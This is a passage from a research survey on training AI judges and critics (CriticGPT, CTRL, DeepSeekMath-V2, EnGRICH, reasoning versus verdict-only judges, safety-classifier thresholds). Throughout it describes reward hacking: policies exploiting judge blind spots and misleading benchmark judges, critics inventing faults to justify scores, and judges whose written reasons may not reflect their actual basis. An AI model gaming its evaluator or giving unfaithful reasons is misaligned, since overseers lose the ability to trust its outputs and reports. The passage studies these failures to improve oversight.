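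Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, applied a similar design to answers about images and videos, using human critiques. More than 50 annotators scored and ranked answers and wrote short explanations. GPT-4o then expanded these explanations under instructions not to add new content. The training loss combines a term for imitating the expanded critiques with a Bradley–Terry loss for the scores.

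The strictest test counts a question as correct only if the model ranks every pair of answers to it correctly. A reward model without critiques got about 50% of questions right. Learning from the annotators' short notes improved the result by 5%, and learning from the expanded notes improved it by 17%. When the model was given human critiques at test time, it reached about 90%. The people who wrote those critiques had already ranked the answers, so the critiques may have revealed the ranking. Still, this suggests that the model was much better at using a good critique than at writing one.

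The training method may have widened this gap. The scoring layer learned only from the expanded human critiques, but at test time it had to use the model's own, which were probably worse. CLoud avoids this mismatch by training the scoring layer on the model's own critiques. In both systems, the imitation loss rewards text that resembles the reference critiques, and nothing in training checks whether the model's own critiques are true.

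### Human raters as graders

The best-known early attempt to grade critiques directly is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that grading critiques is difficult because raters may not know which bugs a program contains. They may miss a serious bug that the critique also misses, or be unable to check an obscure claim.

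The team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then compared three model-written critiques with their own description, rating whether each critique found the bug, missed other serious problems, or contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and gave each an overall rating. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

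Knowing about a specific bug made the contractors' preferences much more consistent. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to less consistent ratings.

CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The team roughly extrapolated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to find as many inserted bugs.

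The paper also makes a rare comparison with verdict-only training, using classifiers trained to predict only whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This suggests that a model can give the wrong verdict on a program and still be able to describe what is wrong with it. But the critics could make several claims about each program, while the classifier had to give one answer.

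Making more claims also has a cost. Longer critiques found more bugs but contained more invented ones. To control this trade-off, the team generated 28 critiques of each program and picked the one with the highest value of

reward + λ · (number of passages criticised)

Suppose one critique has a reward of 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another has a reward of 0.6 and criticises four. With λ = 0.1, their totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so the first scores higher. With λ = 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.8, so the second does. Developers can therefore adjust the balance between recall and precision by changing λ, without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best training data, because testing this would have required a separate round of data collection for each setting.

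Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented bugs, though still more than the critiques people wrote alone.

CriticGPT also helped outside code. It reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. Where it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the examples first called flawless. Part of the difference may come from selection, since the 24% covers only examples where CriticGPT reported a problem.

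However, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose the correct one of two solutions to hard programming-contest problems. The team had sampled many solutions to find a correct one, but the critic had only one attempt at each solution and could not spot the bugs.

Human ratings push a critic to find the kinds of faults that raters can confirm. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Raters also agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique mentioned the known bug, so the training signal is probably weaker for claims about anything other than that bug.

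### The revised work as grader

If the purpose of a critique is to improve something, training can reward the improvement directly. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for programming with a method called CTRL. A fixed model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, uses these rewards to compare eight critiques of the same program, so no person has to rate them.

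Before reinforcement learning, the critic learned by imitation. The team gave the untrained model test results for each program and had it write a critique based on them. They then trained the critic on these critiques without the test results. Both the critic and the model that wrote the programs started from Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 32 billion parameters. On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, one round of revision had these effects, as shares of all problems:

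| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | | | 7.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After imitation | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |

Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with, and the critic trained by imitation led the model to break 38% of those, compared with 11% after reinforcement learning. One likely cause is that the imitated critiques came from a model that had seen the test results. A critic that copies their confident style without this information will sometimes report faults that don't exist.

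Reinforcement learning barely improved the critic's verdicts on whether programs were correct. The average of its F1 scores for passing and failing programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6 after imitation, and then only to 69.1 after reinforcement learning. The main improvement was in the usefulness of the critiques, which would not have shown up in a measure of verdict accuracy.

The trained critic also worked over several rounds, although its training covered only one. After five rounds, 16.24% of the programs passed. The critic also raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and 25.45% after five. But on the newer problems in LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained Qwen model (35.36%) than with those from the trained critic (33.39%).

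A critic rewarded for the revised program can earn that reward with an inaccurate critique. In one example from the paper, a program counts the stretches of a string that have at most k zeros, does the same for ones, and adds the two totals, so it wrongly counts stretches that meet both conditions twice. The critic mentions the overlap but also wrongly claims that the program misses some stretches, and it recommends starting again with nested loops that check each stretch in turn. This could produce a correct program and earn the full reward, even though the original needed only a small correction.

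The advice in this example would also make the program slower, a problem that was common among the revised programs. On LiveCodeBench, 10.54% of Qwen's programs timed out before revision, 16.61% after revision with the trained critic, and 8.93% after revision with GPT-4o as critic. Xie and colleagues attribute the timeouts to more comprehensive solutions. The pass rate still rose, from 30.54% to 33.21%, but the critic apparently led the model to favor thorough solutions over fast ones. Revision with the trained critic also changed programs more than revision after self-critique did, which fits a critic that often recommends a rewrite.

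This kind of training pushes a critic to write whatever makes a particular model produce work that passes a particular set of tests. It discourages an invented fault only if the fault leads to a worse revision. It also needs an automatic test of the result, and many of the tasks that most need an overseer don't have one.

### A second checker as grader

A proof has no set of tests to pass, and a correct final answer doesn't make it valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete proof gets 1, a mostly sound one with small gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Human experts scored the training proofs. At first, the verifier's reward was

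R = F · (1 − |s − s*|)

F is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise, s is the verifier's score, and s* is the experts' score.

A verdict-only reward doesn't depend on the faults the verifier lists. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a case. An analysis that gives 0.5 and identifies the omission receives the full reward, but so does one that gives 0.5 because of a division by zero that never occurs. If the verifier can predict from the difficulty of the problem or the style of the writing that a proof is probably flawed, it still needs a fault to justify the low score, and inventing one takes less work than finding a real one and receives the same reward.

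DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier. It receives the proof and the verifier's analysis, and grades whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. It learned this from experts' grades of earlier analyses. The verifier's reward became

R = F · (1 − |s − s*|) · M

where M is the second checker's grade. If M is 1 for the analysis that identifies the omission and 0 for the one that invents the division by zero, their rewards are now 1 and 0.

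On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. As with CTRL, measuring verdict accuracy alone would have missed the improvement in the critiques. But the second checker provided both the training reward and these quality grades, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to write analyses that this checker favors.

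The method works because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. The second checker only needs to look where the division by zero supposedly happens, while the verifier has to search the whole proof. DeepSeek later used this method to label new proofs automatically, by generating many analyses of each proof and keeping the faults that several checks confirmed.

The second checker mainly protects precision. It grades the faults that the verifier reports, so training gives the verifier little incentive to report more faults once it has found one that justifies the score. One fault may be enough for scoring, but someone repairing the proof needs to know about the others too. The second checker may also make the same mistakes as the verifier, particularly if both start from similar models.

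### Human critiques as graders

Training can also reward an overseer when its critique agrees with one that a person wrote about the same responses, much like matching its reasons to human checklists, as described earlier. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* introduced one such method, RM-NLHF. A language model counts the decisive arguments in the human's critique and in the overseer's, then counts how many match. The reward is the F1 score calculated from these counts.

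Suppose an annotator gave two decisive arguments about the water notices, the word limit and the repeated hours. A judge that gives only the word limit has an F1 of 0.67. If it adds two arguments the annotator did not make, its F1 falls to 0.4. This penalty discourages padding, but naming a real fault that the annotator overlooked lowers the score as much as inventing one.

For pairs without human critiques, RM-NLHF trains a second model to predict the F1 score from the judge's critique alone. The judge then learns that one critique is better than another, but not which point the worse one missed.

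EnGRICH, the method that Li and colleagues compared with a verdict-only reward in the experiments described earlier, keeps the individual points. Its helper model writes a checklist of one to five points for each pair of responses. A second helper then labels each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. If there are m covered, u missing and e misstated points, the critique's grade is

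q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A judgment earns 1 + 0.5q if its verdict is right, 0 if its verdict is wrong, and −1 if its layout is invalid. For the notices, suppose the checklist has three points: A exceeds the limit, A repeats the hours, and B has all the details. A critique that covers only the first two gets a grade of 0.8. If it also claims that B has no phone number, it misstates the third point and its grade falls to 0.67. Inventing a spelling mistake in A doesn't change the grade, because no checklist point concerns spelling. EnGRICH therefore discourages only false claims about the points on its list.

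The checklist also helps when all eight of the judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong, so a reward based only on the verdict would provide no training signal. EnGRICH gives the judge one of its failed critiques, the checklist and the labels, but not the right verdict, and lets it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new judgment replaces the failed one in the group.

Li and colleagues compared six ways of training a judge. Some used all 60,000 pairs and others only the 12,000 with human critiques:

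| Method | Pairs used | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,000 | Imitation of the human critique and verdict |
| DPO | 60,000 | The judge's own right judgments over its wrong ones |
| Verdict-only GRPO | 60,000 | The right verdict |
| Matched reasons | 12,000 | The right verdict, multiplied by agreement with human reasons |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | The right verdict and a measured or predicted F1 |
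| EnGRICH | 60,000 | The right verdict and coverage of the checklist |

The next table gives their accuracy on seven benchmarks, with the Qwen3 judge before the slash and the Gemma judge after it. SCAN and HREF contain mostly general requests, while LitBench and WQ concern writing.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | SCAN | HREF | LitBench | WQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
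| Before training | 72.1 / 71.3 | 52.3 / 44.1 | 69.9 / 65.8 | 75.7 / 76.0 | 52.1 / 57.8 | 62.8 / 67.0 | 55.5 / 59.6 | 62.9 / 63.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.2 / 74.3 | 46.2 / 52.9 | 65.1 / 66.5 | 72.2 / 75.7 | 57.0 / 61.7 | 60.5 / 63.8 | 56.6 / 61.5 | 61.4 / 65.2 |
| DPO | 74.3 / 76.4 | 60.0 / 52.8 | 72.1 / 69.8 | 76.2 / 77.5 | 57.0 / 60.4 | 64.3 / 69.3 | 57.0 / 61.8 | 65.8 / 66.9 |
| Verdict-only GRPO | 75.2 / 75.8 | 62.3 / 55.6 | 73.8 / 72.6 | 74.6 / 75.2 | 56.2 / 64.3 | 63.3 / 66.7 | 56.1 / 61.9 | 65.9 / 67.4 |
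| Matched reasons | 74.5 / 74.9 | 60.4 / 53.6 | 73.6 / 71.2 | 74.4 / 75.6 | 58.2 / 63.5 | 63.5 / 65.8 | 56.5 / 61.6 | 65.9 / 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 75.0 / 75.6 | 61.5 / 54.8 | 74.0 / 71.9 | 75.2 / 76.0 | 57.2 / 63.4 | 63.8 / 67.2 | 57.0 / 61.5 | 66.3 / 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 77.1 / 77.7 | 65.4 / 59.9 | 75.1 / 74.7 | 77.5 / 78.3 | 62.6 / 66.9 | 65.7 / 69.6 | 61.2 / 65.2 | 69.2 / 70.3 |

Imitating human critiques had the lowest average of the six methods for both judges, and left the Qwen judge less accurate than before training. It used only a fifth of the pairs, which may explain part of its poor result. RM-NLHF and verdict-only GRPO used the same pairs, so they are easier to compare. RM-NLHF was 0.3 points better than verdict-only GRPO for Qwen and 0.2 points worse for Gemma, so a single grade for agreement with human critiques did not improve verdicts here.

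EnGRICH was the most accurate method on every benchmark, with averages about three points above RM-NLHF's. Removing parts of the method helps to identify where the gain came from. The table gives the average accuracy and the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques, meaning those with an F1 of at most 0.5 against the human critique, again with Qwen before Gemma:

| Version of EnGRICH | Average accuracy | Unreliable critiques |
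|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.2 / 70.3 | 28.1% / 17.1% |
| No reward for covering the checklist | 66.9 / 68.2 | 34.2% / 25.8% |
| No second attempt after eight failures | 68.3 / 69.3 | 30.5% / 19.9% |
| Checklists used only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs | 67.2 / 67.4 | 32.7% / 22.1% |
| Checklist writer fixed after learning from human critiques | 66.2 / 66.7 | 33.9% / 23.0% |

Judges trained with a fixed checklist writer were about as accurate as those trained with a verdict-only reward. Most of EnGRICH's advantage therefore depended on continuing to train the checklist writer alongside the judge. During this joint training, the writer gets a higher reward when its checklist grades critiques with correct verdicts above critiques with wrong ones. This reward is the writer's only training signal on the 48,000 pairs without human critiques.

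As with Rubric-ARM, the writer can therefore earn a reward for a poor criterion that happens to favour the right verdict. Two results suggest this was not a serious problem here. Continued training reduced the share of unreliable critiques, and GPT-5.5 found that the checklists had become more accurate when it checked those for 200 questions. It checked whether the points were true, but not whether they mattered or whether the list was complete.

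The team repeated the training with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques, keeping the pairs and verdicts the same. More critiques improved both the judges' accuracy and the quality of what they wrote. But on pairs that every judge in the comparison got right, EnGRICH's claims still matched the annotators' with an F1 of only 0.18 for Qwen and 0.19 for Gemma.

Li and colleagues also had two other models use each judge's critiques to revise answers to maths, coding and general questions. EnGRICH's critiques led to the largest gains. However, each judge also chose which two of eight candidate answers to revise, so better choices may explain some of the improvement.

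Finally, the team used four of the Gemma judges to train a small Qwen policy. With EnGRICH as the judge, the policy scored 87.1% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 84.8% before training and between 83.6% and 84.1% with the other three judges. Its win rate in creative writing was 21.4%, compared with 15.2% before training and at most 19.7% with the others. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.8%, compared with between 40.2% and 40.5% for the other trained policies. The judges differed in both the accuracy of their verdicts and the quality of their critiques, so these results don't show which of the two made the policy better.

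## Judges trained in different formats, compared by the policies they train

Most comparisons so far score a judge on a fixed set of responses. A judge that makes few mistakes there can still train a bad policy if the policy learns to exploit those mistakes. Lai and colleagues trained policies in *R-Align*, but with only a handful of judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared more formats with tighter controls.

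### One strong judge and four kinds of training

A strong judge takes the place of human annotators in this experiment. It is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and it scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9 after reasoning about each one. Smaller Qwen3 judges then learned to reproduce its scores in four ways:

- Judges trained on verdicts learned to output the score and nothing else.
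- A judge trained on verdicts with rubrics did the same, but also read a list of criteria that the strong judge had written for the request.
- Judges trained by reward alone wrote their own reasoning before the score, under a verdict-only reward.
- Judges with copied reasoning learned to imitate the strong judge's reasoning and score, and then trained with the same reward.

If s is the strong judge's score and ŝ the small judge's, the reward is

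R = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

A judge earns −1 for an invalid score and 0.95 for giving a 5 where the strong judge gave a 7. For the judges with copied reasoning, this last stage mostly repaired malformed outputs, which fell from 5–10% to less than 1%, so nearly all of the difference between these judges and the others came from the copying.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the judge used in training and the strong judge scored each policy's responses to 1,000 new requests.

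This design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which fitted a simple curve to the score that a policy receives from the reference judge:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score rises until d reaches about 2.7, then declines, returning to zero at about 7.4. Meanwhile, the score from the judge used in training can keep rising. This divergence is the usual sign of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits its judge's mistakes instead of improving.

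### Similar agreement, different policies

Agreement in the next table is Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so in the table 100 means identical scores and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column describes how the strong judge's rating of the policies changed.

| Training of the judge | Size | Agreement with the strong judge | Strong judge's rating of the policies |
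|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 14B | 87.8 | Ends low |
| Verdicts with rubrics | 14B | 89.7 | Ends low |
| Reasoning, reward alone | 4B | 85.1 | Ends low |
| Reasoning, reward alone | 8B | 86.0 | Ends low |
| Copied reasoning, then reward | 4B | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Copied reasoning, then reward | 8B | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Nearly all the policies ended up with close to the maximum score from their own judge, but only judges trained on copied reasoning produced policies that the strong judge also rated highly. The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement, yet their policies had opposite results. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement (third column) would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics, whose policies ended badly.

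One reason is that Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 responses that other models had written, before any policy had adapted to the judge. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a reward model that ranked every response correctly but gave them nearly equal rewards trained a worse policy than less accurate models did. This effect probably matters less in Liu's experiment, because GRPO rescales the rewards.

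The most informative comparison involves the judges trained by reward alone. They wrote reasoning before every score, yet their policies fared no better than those trained with bare verdicts. Writing before a verdict, even with the extra computation it allows, was evidently not enough to produce better policies. The strong judge also wrote the rubrics, but without seeing the response, so they could not show how it would assess that response. Copied reasoning does show this, in close to a thousand tokens per response, whereas a verdict is a single digit. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising the process of judging can be critical. Their results fit this conclusion, but the process the judges learned to copy was that of the same model that later graded the policies.

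### Judge size and length of reasoning

With larger verdict-only judges, the policies peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined even with the 14B judge. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the decline at any of the four strengths tried. The 1.7B judge with copied reasoning slowed the decline but did not stop it. Reasoning from an untrained 4B model improved the policies only slightly.

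To vary the length of the reasoning, the team had the strong judge reason with low, medium or high effort and trained an 8B judge on each version:

| Effort | Average length | Agreement | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 | Worst reward hacking of the three |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, especially for one of the policies |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 | Highest ratings from the strong judge |

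Judges with longer reasoning produced better-rated policies, but they also had higher agreement, and the low-effort judge had 125,000 training examples instead of about 165,000. Comparing judges across the two tables avoids the difference in agreement. The medium-effort judge, the 8B judge trained by reward alone and the 4B judge with full copied reasoning all score within a tenth of a point of 86 for agreement, but the first judge's policy was rated middling, the second's low and the third's high.

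### What the strong judge's rating is worth

The most successful policy got its high ratings by producing outputs that misled both the strong judge and the judge used in a popular benchmark but did not help users.

The comparison of formats can therefore favor copied reasoning even when both policies are equally bad. Suppose the strong judge tends to overlook invented promises, such as the rent refund in notice C. A small judge trained on bare verdicts might instead overrate headings. The policy it trains will add more and more headings, the strong judge will mark them down, and the result will count as reward hacking. A small judge trained to copy the strong judge's reasoning may also have learned not to check promises. The policy it trains will invent refunds, neither judge will mark them down, and the result will count as a success.

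So a high rating from the strong judge is weak evidence of quality when the small judge learned to reason from that same judge. But it is still good evidence that copying the strong judge's reasoning transfers its preferences, including some that verdicts alone don't convey. This transfer is useful to a developer who has reason to trust those preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a judge distilled from a single teacher inherits the teacher's biases, and recommends checking it against independent human annotations.

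*Rubric Dropout* also reduces the problem by taking the reference judge from a different model family. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's whole curve up or down, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. A falling reference rating is therefore convincing evidence of reward hacking. But a blind spot shared by both judges inflates the ratings more as the policy learns to exploit it, so a reference rating that doesn't fall is much weaker evidence against reward hacking.

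A different judge may share the blind spot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept a wrong answer when they would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest when the judge and the model it judged came from the same family or provider. GPT-4.1, the benchmark judge that the policy misled, and the strong judge both come from OpenAI.

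Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, the usual formula is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 questions, whereas less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

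Tasks with known answers need no reference judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school maths problems, with untrained language models as judges. The judge read a solution and answered whether it was correct, without reasoning and without the right answer. These are the results after 150 steps for a policy with half a billion parameters and three Qwen2.5 judges:

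| Judge | Solutions accepted, before and after | Solutions correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| 3B | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| 7B | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The size effect in Liu's experiment also appears when the measure is actual correctness. Larger judges from one family were harder to fool, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 policy-judge pairings. Rewarding correct answers directly raised accuracy by 5.4 points for the larger of the two policies. Wang did not train any judges or compare formats, so nobody yet knows whether copied reasoning would pass this kind of test.

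### An experiment with the opposite ranking

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar experiment on creative writing, in which the judges without reasoning did better. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. It gave its verdicts without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned from these verdicts. Some were fine-tuned on the verdict alone, while others wrote out reasoning and were rewarded for the right verdict.

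Judges that reasoned agreed with the reference judge more often than judges that did not, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained by the judges that did not reason reached a higher peak rating. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the 95% interval for the gap was entirely above zero. Policies trained by the judges that reasoned also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others.

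Further training could make a judge less useful. One 4B judge agreed with the reference judge 79.2% of the time, and a later version of it agreed 82.3% of the time, but the earlier version trained a better policy.

These results conflict with Liu's less than they seem to. The reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' experiment learned by reward alone, and judges trained that way also produced poorly rated policies in Liu's. They had no reference reasoning to copy because the reference judge wrote none. Raychev's team did try training a 4B judge to copy reasoning from an untrained Qwen3-32B, but this raised its agreement only from 60.0% to 64.7%, while training by reward reached 83.2%. They did not use the resulting judge to train policies.

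Both experiments also have the weakness that the reference judge gave its highest ratings to policies trained by judges that worked the way it did. Copied reasoning did better when the reference judge reasoned, but not when it answered directly, where direct answers did better. Resemblance to the reference judge could therefore explain both results even if neither format is better. Raychev and colleagues raise a related possibility, that on unfamiliar text the small judges and the reference judge fall back on preferences they shared before training. They also had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from both kinds of policy. It preferred stories from policies trained by judges without reasoning in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories from such a policy opened with the same line.

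To separate the effect of a judge's format from the effect of its resemblance to the reference judge, an experiment would need two reference judges, one that reasons and one that does not. It would have to train small judges in every format on each reference judge's labels. People, or at least a model from another family, would then have to rate the policies trained with those small judges.

### Accuracy and bias on fixed comparisons

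For uses that involve no policy training, such as ranking finished models, results on a fixed set matter more. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with their built-in thinking mode on or off. They did not train the models as judges, so this compares ways of using one model. The table gives the accuracy of the 4B model and its average computation relative to the first row:

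| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| No thinking, with a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| No thinking, with a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| No thinking, with seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
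| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Thinking added 10.5 points on average, nearly all of it on difficult comparisons, maths and code. In ordinary chat, both modes were right about 93% of the time on the same items, which left little room for improvement. A rubric did better than thinking on safety, probably because the right verdict depends on a policy that a model cannot work out by reasoning. Even with thinking, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety.

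Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4B model kept its verdict after they changed something irrelevant:

| Change | No thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The two responses swap places | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| A note that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A note naming the author as a person or a known model | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| A note about the author's gender, race or health | 87.8% | 93.2% |
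| An unrelated fact about the author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| The worse response made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

The averages improved for every bias, with a few exceptions in individual categories. On Chat Hard, for example, notes naming the author changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on. In the earlier test with falsely labelled summaries, prompting five judges to reason first made them follow the labels more. Reasoning therefore reduces bias for some models and cues, but not for all.

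### When false alarms must be rare

Accuracy weights a missed fault and a false alarm equally. An overseer that screens millions of harmless messages must produce very few false alarms, so developers raise the score at which it reports a problem. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested how well judges work under this restriction. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect unsafe text, using data that included reasoning, and ran it with and without reasoning. The score was the probability the model assigned to the word "Unsafe".

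Suppose it screens 10,000 safe messages and 1,000 unsafe ones. At the average rates in the study, this would happen:

| Setting | False alarms | Unsafe messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, ordinary threshold | 1,530 | 769 |
| With reasoning, at most 1% false alarms | 100 | 138 |
| Without reasoning, at most 1% false alarms | 100 | 400 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate at the ordinary threshold, but under the strict limit on false positives it caught only about a third as many unsafe messages. This happened because reasoning pushed the model's probabilities towards 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. In one case, a model gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterwards. If 3% of safe messages score above 99%, a threshold that flags only 1% of them must be even higher, and most unsafe messages fall below it. Without reasoning,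 the model's mistakes had more moderate scores, so a threshold could separate them from the clear cases.

Fine-tuning also had opposite effects with and without reasoning. Under the 1% limit, it raised the share of unsafe messages caught by 8.2 percentage points over the original model without reasoning, but lowered it by 15.7 points with reasoning. The gain resembles Wadhwa's finding that rationales can help a model that does not write them before answering, though the labels could equally explain it here.

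CovidQA, where the task is to detect answers that a source does not support, is one exception. At the 1% limit, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of these answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its reasoning produced few false alarms on this dataset to begin with. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the figure to 79.2%, and on the other datasets the average was usually about as good as the better mode. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked much worse than reading the probability, and often caught nothing under the strict limit.

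This may also affect policy training. Liu's rewards were averages of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, so a judge that put 70% on 8 and 30% on 9 gave a reward of 8.3. If reasoning pushes these probabilities to extremes, the rewards lose much of that fine distinction, though neither study tested this.

### The cost of a judgment

Estimates of the resources a judge uses when it reasons range from less than twice to 150 times what it uses without reasoning, mainly because they measure different things. Jayarao and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, and a token takes roughly the same number of operations whether the model reads it or writes it. In ordinary chat, thinking made the 4B model use about four times as much computation to write its output, but reading the two responses took most of the computation, so the total rose only by a factor of 1.5. The model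 without thinking also wrote a fair amount of text, which narrows the gap further.

Reasoning makes an overseer slower, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared a 3-billion-parameter safety model that reasons for about a hundred tokens with a 2-billion-parameter one that reads the text once and returns a probability. The smaller model was about 150 times faster. It was also slightly better at recognising harmful responses, with an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6, but worse on harmful requests, at 75.9 against 78.7. The two have different base models, so the accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The speed matters most when the overseer has to check an answer after each sentence, while the user is reading it.

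In policy training, Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs for the reasoning judge and another 32 for the policy. Training took about 120 hours, or about 3,800 GPU-hours for the judge alone. When the judge compared responses in pairs, training took about six times as long on the same hardware, because eight responses form 28 pairs. The pattern of results was the same as with single scores.

Developers can save some of this by having the model reason only about difficult cases. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a safety model that learns from three versions of every example: one with only the verdict, one with full reasoning, and one with reasoning only for the rules that a teacher model had marked as difficult to apply. In the third mode, the model first predicts how difficult each rule is to apply and skips the reasoning if it predicts an easy decision. The saving depends on the model identifying difficult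 cases before reasoning about them.

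## Whether overseers trained on reasons are faithful or only persuasive

Written reasoning makes an overseer slower and more expensive, but developers hope it will give people an account of each verdict that they can rely on. The training methods described so far reward reasons that resemble a reference, pass a check or lead to a better revision. None of these rewards depends on whether the reasons produced the verdict. They can make reasons plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, but only a separate test can establish whether the reasons are faithful.

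### What agreement with human reasons measures

Three judges could all prefer notice B and write that A breaks the 100-word limit and repeats the hours. A counting judge counts the words in writing and bases its decision on the count. A reporting judge recognizes while reading that A is too long, chooses B for that reason, and then writes the reason down. A length judge picks whichever response is shorter, then lists the faults an annotator would have listed.

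| Judge | Agreement with human reasons | Request changed to "at least 100 words" | Written count for A changed from 120 to 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Full | Switches to A | May change its verdict |
| Reporting | Full | Switches to A | Keeps B |
| Length | Full | Keeps B | Keeps B |

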